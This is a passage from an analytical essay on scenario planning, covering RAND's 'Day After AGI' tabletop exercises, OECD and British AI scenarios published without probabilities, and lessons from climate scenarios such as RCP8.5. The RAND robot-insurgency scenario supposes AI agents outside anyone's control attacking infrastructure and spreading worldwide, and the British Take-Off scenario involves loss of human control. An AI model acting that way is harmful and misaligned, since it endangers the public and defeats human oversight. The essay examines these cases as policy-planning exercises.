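The designers wrote the rules, and facilitators ran 43 games over four years. In 2024 they published lessons based on the facilitators' experience. One was that races to develop AI are destabilising. The game's design contributed a lot to this finding, since players usually race when the game is about an AI race.

The facilitators also saw players reach international agreements and then struggle to make them hold. This is more likely to have come from play, because players could choose whether to sign and whether to comply. One unusually suspicious group also can't account for a pattern across dozens of sessions. But the facilitators were recalling games they had run themselves, and they may have best remembered the sessions that matched their expectations.

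### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND has run a series of shorter exercises called "Day After AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at any intellectual task.) RAND's Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in one year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Players took the roles of senior American officials advising the president, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out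 the attack and are spreading around the world.

RAND's researchers wrote both turns beforehand, so the crisis in the second turn was the same whatever the players recommended in the first. The sessions therefore can't show whether any response would have worked. An umpire could have adjusted the second turn to reflect the players' choices, for instance by ruling that isolating data centres on the first day slowed the agents down.

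One of the main findings was that the government needs to identify an attacker quickly. The organisers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked players to consider who it was, so the subject was bound to come up. But the players added an explanation of why it mattered. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise forces to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If the AI agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks, and they did not think the government could do both. They then looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

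Repeating the session with different people made some results more credible. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and the rest were current or former officials. Only one of the twelve players in the third session came from government, but all eleven in the fourth did. Players in every session doubted that the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines, so the doubt was not specific to either group. By contrast, the public's reaction came up in only two sessions. The sessions were not exact repeats, because the researchers changed the scenario slightly between them.

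The format favours conclusions that call for more preparation. RAND's researchers ask players what capabilities they wish they had and what plans they would want ready, and then report the answers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists better biological surveillance and more intelligence work among the proposed capabilities. These may well be worth having, but players facing an imaginary disaster will rarely say that they have everything they need, and the published format gives them no budget to allocate. The government would learn more about the value of surveillance if players had to cut something else to pay for it.

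### Safeguards

An opposing team needs the freedom to win. Organisers can set limits before play, such as a ban on chemical weapons, and tell everyone about them. If they have to restart play for practical reasons, they should record the result so far and why they restarted. In the minister's exercise, the opposing team might be college heads who want to keep the coding courses and are allowed to use any legal delaying tactic.

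Several sessions are better than one, especially if organisers deliberately change something between them. Repeating the game with new players tests whether a result depends on who played, and changing one rule tests whether it depends on the design. RAND could tell half of its groups at the start that rogue AI agents were responsible for the attack. If those groups still prioritised tracing attacks faster, the finding would depend less on the information having been withheld. The minister's officials could play once with a two-week approval process and once with a four-month one. If the coding courses survive both times, the longer delay isn't the reason.

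Organisers should also publish the umpire's rulings, with reasons. Van Riper's report includes a table that lists the naval officer's judgment and the controllers' ruling for each ship, so anyone can see which ships were returned to the exercise. A tabletop exercise could keep a similar record of what the player tried, what the umpire decided and what would have happened under the next most plausible ruling. This is probably the easiest safeguard to adopt, though organisers may have to withhold parts of the record if real security plans come up.

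Finally, someone who did not design the exercise should write the report. At RAND, dedicated notetakers recorded the discussion, but RAND analysts picked out the findings. Cass-Beggs and da Mota invited participants to comment on a draft, which helps, but the authors still decided what to change. An outside writer could work from the notes, the umpire's record, and a list of findings the organisers wrote down before play. If a finding was already on that list, the writer should check whether the players had a real chance to contradict it.

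## Publishing scenarios without probabilities

After writing scenarios or watching people play them out, organisers must decide whether to tell readers how likely each one is. Two official sets of AI scenarios published in 2026 leave out probabilities and describe every scenario only as plausible. A minister can use such a set to look for weaknesses in her retraining courses, but it gives her little help deciding which are worth paying to fix.

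### The OECD and British sets

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four ways AI could develop. They wrote the paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which offers it as a baseline for analysing AI's effects.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Stalls | Many tasks that take a person hours, but not reliably | Detailed prompts, context and checking |
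| Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month | General directions and limits |
| Progress Accelerates | Cognitive tasks as well as people or better | Collaboration where necessary |

Each scenario also includes scores for AI on nine abilities, where 5 means roughly human level. In Progress Accelerates, AI reaches 5 on seven of them and 4 on the two that involve physical work. Each scenario has two variants, such as "Digital-Only AI" for Progress Continues and "Superintelligence" for Progress Accelerates.

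Hobbs and colleagues drew on published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolation from past trends. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four scenarios. They assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, and they add that the scenarios do not cover every plausible future.

The paper does list evidence for and against the plausibility of each scenario, but leaves readers to weigh it. For example, the Progress Accelerates scenario depends partly on AI tools speeding up AI research. The paper cites two trials in which such tools sped up programmers' work, by 26% and 30%, and one in which they slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

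Progress Accelerates also assumes that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete happens 10% faster than the one before. Titotal's criticism of much the same assumption in the *AI 2027* model is weaker here, because Hobbs and colleagues claim only that progress could speed up like this. But a reader can't tell how likely they think it is.

The Government Office for Science took the same approach in its June 2026 update, but described it differently, putting the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its report. So someone else in government could still estimate the likelihoods, though the office doesn't suggest who.

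### The case for leaving likelihoods out

AI experts do not share a model that could produce probabilities for these scenarios. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Track records can't show who is right, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and someone who is good at forecasting next year's AI test scores may be bad at forecasting that.

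Numbers can also look more exact than they are. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automating labour also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which may explain part of the 69-year gap. But the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Brookings cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who once put a 90% chance on AI matching human abilities between 2005 and 2025. He later called this "complete gibberish" and asked where he had got the numbers.

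Publishing probabilities draws attention to the most likely scenario, and people may treat a small probability as zero. Brookings recounts that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. For such cases, the sociologist Lee Clarke recommends "possibilistic thinking", or asking what an event would do instead of how likely it is. Brookings' best example is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. Players discovered that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those weaknesses were worth knowing about whether the chance of an attack was one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

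Arguing over the numbers could also stop the work. Delegations from nine countries, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, contributed to the OECD paper. Some of the experts consulted thought superintelligence plausible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. An average of their views might have matched nobody's. If a government published a 7% chance of AI escaping human control, ministers would spend weeks defending that figure. Neither paper gives the risk of such disputes as a reason for leaving out probabilities, but it probably matters in practice.

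Another objection to assigning probabilities is technical: they add up to 100% only if the outcomes can't overlap and the list is complete. Shell's planners avoided probabilities in the 1970s partly for this reason. The British scenarios overlap by design, since the office expects the real future to include elements of all five. The OECD's list is incomplete. The British scenarios also leave out new UK government policy, so a probability for Take-Off would be the chance of Take-Off if the government introduced no new policy until 2030.

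This last objection is easier to answer than the others, because authors can put probabilities on broad classes of outcome instead of on the stories. Hobbs and colleagues already plot their four scenarios by the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. If they drew boundaries between the scenarios on that scale, every possible value in 2030 would fall into exactly one class.

### Planning without agreed odds

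Sarma and colleagues make the strongest practical argument for going ahead without probabilities. They draw a comparison with defence planners, who prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on its odds. They want governments to pick AI scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, especially those nobody has prepared for. They add that plans for the harder scenarios often prove useful in easier ones, and they warn against planning around futures that seem both comfortable and probable.

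This argument is weaker when preparation costs more. Consider again the government that would lose 60 if AI progress were fast and it had not prepared. A contingency plan that costs 0.1 and would reduce that loss by 6 is worth writing if the chance of fast progress is above 0.1 ÷ 6, or one in 60. An adviser who puts the chance at 2% and another who puts it at 40% should both want the plan, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. Full preparation costs 10 and is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in six. The two advisers would disagree about whether to do it, and the government can't choose well without some view of whose estimate is closer to the truth.

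So the argument works for plans, exercises and other cheap measures, which is mostly what Sarma and colleagues recommend, but not for a large programme that would be wasted if progress were slow. They warn that people could use the serious consequences of being unprepared to justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Brookings gives the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. It blames this kind of thinking for the excessive alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes.

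Preparing for an unlikely scenario can also make a different disaster more likely. Brookings cites research by the cognitive scientist Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks encouraged the military to keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, which raised the risk of an accidental war. Similarly, a government that prepares only for an AI race with a rival might speed up its own developers and leave them less time for safety work.

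### What "plausible" hides

Both sets already reflect a judgment about likelihood, because choosing the scenarios meant deciding which futures were plausible enough to include. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, a 2013 article, defines a sufficiently plausible scenario as one with enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable". Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and futures that fall short are left out.

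Of the two official sets, only the OECD's has a scenario in which AI stays at about its 2025 level until 2030. Even the lowest capability score in the British set assumes further progress. The two teams were in contact, as Hobbs is among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British set. The British office may have left out such a scenario because models had already improved a good deal by June, or it may have had a stricter standard for including a scenario. Readers can't tell which, because neither team published its standard.

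A standard for plausibility can also be wrong. In 2020 Brookings advised scenario writers to change as little about the world as possible and not to rely on kinds of machine learning that did not yet exist. A planner who followed that advice would probably have left out much of what came next. Hobbs and colleagues attribute a good part of recent progress to training models to reason step by step, which they call a notable departure from earlier methods.

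Brookings points out that publishing scenarios without probabilities does not stop decision-makers from fixing on one scenario or treating some as likelier than others. Users of climate scenarios had done the same years before. The simplest way to assign probabilities is to give every scenario equal weight. A reader who does this with the OECD set will give accelerating progress and a stall a 25% chance each. With the British set, the same reader will give a take-off 20% and a stall 0%. These numbers come only from how many scenarios each team wrote, which is also the flaw in the minister's rule.

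Other readers choose weights more deliberately but don't state them. When Britain's health department kept only the three high-capability scenarios, it in effect gave the other two a weight of zero. That may have been a good judgment, but it would have been easier to challenge if the department had stated it as a number.

The lack of probabilities also helps people who have already made up their minds. Suppose the heads of the colleges that teach the minister's coding courses want her to renew the courses. They can tell her that OECD researchers consider it plausible that AI progress will stall. A company selling courses on managing AI systems can tell her that the same researchers consider it plausible that AI will surpass people at most cognitive work. Both statements are accurate, and she can't use the paper to judge which outcome is more likely. Even with published probabilities, each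 side could look for a forecaster it liked, but it would then have to explain why that forecaster was better than the others.

Authors who leave out probabilities also protect themselves from being proved wrong. The OECD scenarios range from no progress to superintelligence, so almost anything that happens by 2030 would fit one of them. An official who was certain of one outcome can still learn from that range, but someone who already knew that experts disagree will learn much less.

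Nobody can say confidently how much this harms real decisions. Gong, Lempert and colleagues noted in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) that little research had tested how scenarios and forecasts affect people's choices.

### Likelihoods that return unannounced

The Government Office for Science tried to keep likelihood out of its report, but it wrote in its key findings that AI systems "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, that global competition "is expected to continue", and that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". The office says readers should not take these findings as predictions, because they reflect structural features that recur across the scenarios.

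One of the five scenarios, Open Frontier, contradicts the key finding on market concentration. In it, many companies and countries compete to build the best models, and access gets the highest possible score. If the office expects the market to stay highly concentrated, it must consider Open Frontier less likely than not. This is useful to a team working on competition law, but the team has to work it out by comparing the finding with the scenario. A minister who reads only the findings will not know about the contradiction.

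The office's guidance also suggests that users consider whether a proposal or a sudden shock would make some scenarios more likely. A team can answer without knowing any scenario's probability, since it only has to say whether the probability would go up or down. But then it can't say whether the change matters. A policy that halves the chance of Take-Off is worth far more if that chance was 20% than if it was 0.2%.

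Hobbs and colleagues asked their nine interviewees what level of performance they expected AI to reach by 2030. The answers matched the two middle scenarios, Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but this finding appears in a one-page chapter near the end of the paper. The executive summary mentions only that the experts agreed that no scenario could be discounted and that they had little confidence in their predictions. An official who reads only the summary would not learn that the experts expected AI performance in line with two of the four scenarios.

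The finding is weak evidence about what will happen. The OECD team consulted only nine people, and picked them for their knowledge of computer science and robotics, not their skill at forecasting. The published list of questions did not ask for probabilities, and someone who expects progress to slow may still see a 30% chance that it will accelerate. The nine experts also gave their views before much of the past year's progress. But the summary could have said all this in two sentences, and the OECD team could have asked the experts for rough probabilities.

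### Weaker statements

Authors who don't want to give a probability for each scenario could still describe its likelihood in less precise terms. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) argues that some distinctions scenario planners have long accepted are unproductive.

A ranking is the most obvious compromise, but it combines the faults of both approaches. It directs attention to the most likely scenario, which is what people who leave out probabilities want to avoid, and it doesn't give planners enough information to decide how much to spend. If the OECD scenarios covered every outcome without overlapping, the one ranked last could have any probability from zero to 25%. The government that should prepare only if the chance of fast progress is above one in six would still not know whether to prepare. Naming only the most likely outcome is no better. Kokotajlo and Lifland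 described *AI 2027* as roughly their most likely outcome, and many readers took away only the date.

Another option is to rate the evidence, as Sarma and colleagues do for the signals that people use to predict AGI. They rate trends in computing power as highly robust and give forecasts of specific dates a low rating. A similar rating for each scenario would show readers how much to trust the case for it. But Sarma and colleagues say they are rating how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Similarly, there could be strong evidence that a scenario is possible even if it is unlikely to happen.

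Some scenario planners would replace probability with surprise. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed that people judge how surprised they would be by each outcome. Several rival outcomes can all score zero, meaning none would be surprising. The score for "either A or B" is the lower of the two separate scores, so adding a scenario doesn't change the scores of the others. Surprise scores therefore suit an incomplete list of scenarios better than probabilities do. But if neither a stall nor an acceleration would surprise the government, it still can't tell whether to spend 10 preparing for the acceleration.

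A range is more useful than a single estimate. Suppose a group of experts puts the chance of accelerating progress at between 5% and 30%. The whole range is above one in 60, the threshold for writing a contingency plan, so the government should write one. The threshold for preparing fully, one in six, falls inside the range, so that decision depends on which experts are right, and officials know the disagreement is worth more work. A range also shows how much the experts disagree, which an average would hide. In a large enough group, however, somebody will say 1% and somebody else 95%, so authors would probably have to report the range for the middle half of the group and describe the outliers separately. Readers may still plan around the midpoint.

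Authors could at least say what they mean by "plausible". Hobbs and colleagues could have written that they included only scenarios they considered at least 5% likely. This would not single out a favourite or require the experts to agree on more exact probabilities, but it would limit what an advocate could claim. If four scenarios can't overlap and each is at least 5% likely, any three of them have a combined probability of at least 15%. The college heads could still quote Progress Stalls to the minister, but she would know that planning for it alone meant ignoring at least a 15% chance of something else.

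Some experts might refuse to put the chance of AI surpassing people by 2030 as high as 5%. The paper could then lower the figure to 1% or report how many of the group objected. Readers would learn more from either than from the word "plausible", which two experts can both accept even if one means one in a hundred and the other means one in three.

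## What happened when climate scenarios carried no probabilities

Climate researchers have published scenarios without probabilities for more than 25 years, long enough to see how readers use them. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, released 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, which researchers had produced with six computer models and a wide range of assumptions. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* assigns no likelihoods and warns that there is no "best-guess" scenario, either in the set or in the research behind it.

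### The 2001 exchange in *Nature*

In 2001 the IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that policymakers couldn't judge the danger from such a wide range without knowing which parts of it were likely. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), he and others thought experts should supply the probabilities, because decision-makers would otherwise make up their own without the established techniques for controlling bias.

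Two of the researchers behind the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied that July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted research on "all the potential outcomes" instead of guesses about which were most likely. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities by repeating a measurement many times, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, stressed the related difficulty that people react to forecasts. If experts announced that very high emissions were likely, governments might cut emissions and prove them wrong.

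The argument about repetition rules out only probabilities based on counting past cases. Schneider wanted experts to give their degrees of belief, which people routinely form about one-off events such as elections. The problem of people reacting is harder, but experts can avoid part of it by estimating how likely high emissions are if governments adopt no new climate policy. Dessai and Hulme saw promise in combining conditional probabilities with scenarios. They thought it was still unclear whether probabilities help governments adapt to climate change, and expected the answer to depend on the analysis's purpose and timescale.

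Schneider's prediction came true that same July, when climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely. As with equal weights on the OECD set, the resulting probabilities depended on how many scenarios of each kind the teams had written.

### Morgan and Keith on storylines

Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, made a different complaint in *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), arguing that detailed storylines make people overconfident. Detail makes a story seem likelier than it is (the conjunction fallacy again) and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. People who have read four vivid stories may therefore underestimate the range of possible futures, even though the stories were meant to broaden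 their thinking.

Their alternative starts with a particular decision-maker and the quantities that matter to the decision. A company deciding whether to build a coal plant might care a lot about the carbon price in 2030 and hardly at all about world population. Analysts should think of as many ways as they can for that quantity to turn out very high or very low, and then assign probabilities to ranges of values. Morgan points out in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* that emissions become more uncertain further into the future, so the ranges should widen with time. Even then they may be too narrow, because Morgan and Keith found that past energy projections had been systematically overconfident.

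Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that modelling teams tried two very different stories for a high-emission future. In one, nationalist countries turn inward and stop cooperating on the climate. In the other, the world grows rich on fossil fuels. The two produced fairly similar emissions, so someone who had read only the second story and found it far-fetched might have wrongly dismissed high emissions altogether.

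### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011 researchers published four new pathways for climate modellers to share, again without likelihoods. They called them representative concentration pathways (RCPs) and named each one after its radiative forcing in 2100, which measures how far human activity has upset the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The highest was RCP8.5.

RCP8.5 describes a world with no climate policy and a fast-growing population. Carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold, partly because people turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that this would warm the world 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C.

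McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, recall that this did not look absurd in 2011. Global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%. But the researchers had deliberately picked a pathway from around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, add that emissions in some no-policy scenarios were as low as in RCP4.5, the second-lowest of the four pathways. (The 90th percentile here does not mean a 10% chance. It describes RCP8.5's place among scenarios that modellers had chosen to publish.)

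The modellers who created RCP8.5 wrote that they attached "no likelihood or preference" to any of the pathways, according to a 2019 Carbon Brief article quoted in Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* (2026). Many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual" anyway, as the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) noted. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

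The design of the set probably contributed too. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways that its developers had built without climate policy, so researchers who wanted to know what would happen if governments did nothing had to use a pathway from the top of the range. The vivid storylines Morgan and Keith discuss explain less of this mistake, because a climate modeller could use RCP8.5's numbers without reading about the coal use behind them.

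Researchers used the RCP8.5 pathway widely. In *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*, Pielke (2025), a political scientist and long-standing critic of the pathway, counted 17,000 articles using it on Google Scholar for 2018 to 2021, and 16,900 for 2022 to 2025. He published the second figure in early June 2025, before that period was over, so the yearly rate had probably risen. But a search like this also finds articles that criticise RCP8.5 or mention it in passing. Some of the later articles may also reflect choices made much earlier, because researchers who study the effects of warming have to wait years for climate models to finish running.

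Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They thought it was becoming less plausible every year because coal use had levelled off and clean energy was getting cheaper. They accepted that researchers might still use it, but wanted them to call it an unlikely worst case and include more realistic pathways as well.

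The label matters because people measure the benefit of a policy against what would have happened without it. Current policies would lead to about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5. Someone who thinks the world was heading for RCP8.5 would credit policy and technology with the whole 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues instead start from the average no-policy scenario, which has about 3.5°C of warming, and credit policy and technology with about 0.7°C. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline therefore makes progress look more than twice as large as it probably was. It can also exaggerate the damage that a new policy would prevent.

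### Arguments for keeping RCP8.5

Some climate scientists were unimpressed by the 2020 critique. Mann (2020) made the critique's own charge against it in his title, *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought this would be "not very substantive" if nothing else came of the debate. That seems to underrate the label, which implied how likely the pathway was when its creators had declined to say.

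Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy offered a more technical defence later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions in RCP8.5 from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total, and that of the four pathways, RCP8.5 best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, so this is a reasonable argument for using RCP8.5 to plan for 2050.

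A match between RCP8.5 and actual cumulative emissions is a much weaker argument for using the scenario to plan for 2100, because a change in the emissions trend shows up slowly in cumulative totals. Suppose emissions grow by 2% a year in a scenario but stay flat in reality. After ten years, the scenario's annual emissions are 22% too high, but its ten-year total is only 12% too high. McSweeney and colleagues report that annual emissions over the past decade have tracked RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5.

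Another defence is that warming can make the land and oceans release more carbon dioxide and methane, so moderate human emissions could still produce extreme warming. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, used 841 versions of a simple climate model to estimate the warming if current policies continue. The median was 2.9°C in 2100, with about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by then and a 25% chance by 2150. Those risks are good reasons to study a world that is 4°C warmer, but researchers can do so by combining moderate emissions with strong feedbacks, without assuming that coal use rises fivefold.

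The best defence of RCP8.5 is that planners need a stress test. Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on climate scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". A port authority could sensibly use it to check that a sea wall would be easy to raise later, but would need to know how likely the scenario is before paying for a higher wall now.

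Pielke also wants stress tests but thinks planning for an impossible case wastes money. He says researchers often use "worst case" to mean the most extreme scenario available, and that the worst case for people may not be the hottest one. The pathway that succeeded RCP8.5 in 2017, for example, assumes a very rich world, so a poorer, more unequal world with less warming might be worse to live in.

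### Probabilities added afterwards

Several groups have since tried to supply the missing probabilities. Capellán-Pérez, Arto and colleagues (2016), in *Likelihood of climate change pathways under uncertainty on fossil fuel resource availability*, estimated a 12% chance that emissions would exceed RCP8.5 by 2100 without new climate policies. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5's greenhouse-gas concentrations above 35%. The first team focused on how much fossil fuel people can extract, and the second on how fast economies might grow. Their estimates differ about threefold, which is a large gap for two estimates of much the same thing. Both came before most of the evidence that coal use had levelled off.

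Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, showed experts pairs of ranges for emissions in 2100 and asked which range in each pair was more likely. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly did not consider all levels of emissions equally likely. Their answers also differed from probabilities produced by models. Ho and colleagues suggest that experts may consider factors the models leave out, but may also suffer from groupthink or fail to appreciate slow processes.

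Liu and Raftery (2021) used past trends in each country's population, income and emissions to estimate the chance of keeping warming below 2°C by 2100. They put it at 5% on current trends, and at 26% if every country met its Paris Agreement pledges and kept cutting emissions at the same rate after 2030. Reporting both numbers partly answers the objection that people react to forecasts, because readers can see how much the odds depend on what governments do.

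These attempts show that researchers can put probabilities on emissions, but not that the probabilities deserve much trust. Still, even estimates as different as 12% and 35% would have made it hard to call RCP8.5 the expected outcome. If RCP8.5 had been published in 2011 with a rough range like that, a researcher who called it "business as usual" would have had to explain why they disagreed with the range.

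### The 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which lists RCP8.5 among examples of agencies using scientific information "in a highly misleading manner". The order says that the pathway burns more coal than some estimates of recoverable coal, and that scientists have warned against presenting it as likely.

McSweeney and colleagues trace Trump's criticism to Project 2025, a set of policy proposals that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published in 2023. The proposals included stopping the Environmental Protection Agency from using "unrealistic climate scenarios", such as those based on RCP8.5, from the next administration's first day. The administration probably wanted to weaken climate rules regardless of the scenarios, but this doesn't make its complaint false. Hausfather and Peters, who wanted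 stronger climate policy, had made much the same criticism of treating RCP8.5 as a likely outcome.

The order tells federal employees to be "transparent about the likelihood of the assumptions and scenarios used". It lets agencies rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent". On paper the first rule is close to what Schneider wanted, but he wanted experts to judge likelihood, and the order puts a senior appointee, usually a political one, in charge of investigating violations and correcting scientific information. The order doesn't define "highly unlikely". RCP8.5's creators never gave a figure for its likelihood, so an appointee who wants to exclude a similar scenario has no estimate from its creators to contend with.

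The order also lets agency heads decide how far these rules apply to military and national security matters. Defence planners can therefore keep preparing for improbable wars without the justification required of officials who plan for unlikely levels of warming.

Many scientists were alarmed by the order. The Star Tribune's *Why Trump's push for 'gold-standard science' has researchers alarmed* reports that more than 5,000 people signed a petition saying it had "hijacked" scientific language. A letter published by the office of Democratic Rep. Paul Tonko warned that appointees could use their powers to suppress dissent. But opinion was not unanimous. Taylor's *Ruse or Reform?* (2025) describes three contrasting opinion pieces in the journal *Science* about the order.

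Hausfather called the order's attack on RCP8.5 bizarre, because researchers had already begun to move away from the scenario. Pielke replied that his article counts show little sign of such a move. He also thought the order was too mild in calling RCP8.5 unlikely. He considers it already wrong, because real emissions have fallen so far below it.

In May 2026, after van Vuuren and colleagues had published a replacement set of scenarios, Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues correctly answer that the IPCC does not write or own these scenarios, and that RCP8.5 was never a prediction. But many researchers had treated RCP8.5 as a prediction, which probably makes the second point less persuasive.

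### The replacement set

The new set has seven scenarios, which climate modellers are using for the IPCC's next assessment. Hausfather's estimates of the resulting warming show how they differ:

| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Countries roll back climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
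| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Cuts aim to keep warming likely below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Rapid cuts keep any overshoot of 1.5°C as small as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of greenhouse gases | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |

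The High scenario produces about half as much carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100 as SSP5-8.5, which had replaced RCP8.5 as the top pathway in the previous set. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, puts its emissions at less than half of RCP8.5's. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's implausible, citing cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent trends. High burns more fossil fuel than the world's known, affordable reserves, but they do not rule it out for that reason alone, because better technology or higher prices could make further deposits worth extracting. The order's objection about coal would therefore not be enough on its own to discredit a scenario.

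The percentage ranges in the table describe how the climate might respond to each scenario's emissions, not how likely those emissions are. Van Vuuren and colleagues again decline to estimate that likelihood, and say that studies which do so depend on subjective judgments that other researchers don't widely share.

"The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7" reflects some lessons from RCP8.5. It defines a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", and says the scenarios at the edges of the range are expected to be less likely than those inside it. It also says that the High scenario is not "business as usual" and that the Medium scenario is not the most likely outcome. It drops the no-policy baseline, so no scenario fills the role that RCP8.5 came to play.

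Medium could easily become the next "business as usual", because it is the only scenario that keeps today's policies. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is heading for 2.5°C to 3°C of warming, a range that includes Medium's central estimate but not High's. Hausfather expects governments to keep strengthening their policies, which would make Medium too pessimistic. Readers who find both statements can roughly estimate the odds, but an estimate would have been more useful in the paper that defines the scenarios, where all their users would see it.

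### What carries over to AI scenarios

AI scenario sets without probabilities are open to the same misreading. In the 2026 British set, extremely capable AI appears only in Take-Off, alongside an arms race and a loss of human control. If researchers use Take-Off to represent advanced AI in general, they will repeat what happened with RCP8.5, which was used to represent futures without climate policy because it was the only such pathway. The British office also says that one scenario continues current trends, which is close to calling it "business as usual".

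Evidence that RCP8.5's coal use was unrealistic did not rule out 4°C of warming. Similarly, a critic of AI scenarios who shows that Take-Off's arms race is unlikely has not shown that people will keep control of very capable AI, because they could lose it in other ways.

A big difference is that climate scientists can estimate how much warming will follow from a given path of emissions. They disagree about details but can test their models against physics and more than a century of measurements. Neither the British nor the OECD set includes such a model for AI. Even if the minister knew that Progress Accelerates would come true, she could not look up a range for how many of her graduates would find work.

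AI scenarios also leave less time to correct a mistake. Hausfather and Peters published their critique of RCP8.5 nine years after the pathway was published, and van Vuuren and colleagues published the replacement set six years after that. The OECD and British scenarios stop at 2030. That makes them easier to check than a pathway to 2100, but officials might already have made the decisions a misleading label affected by the time researchers noticed it.

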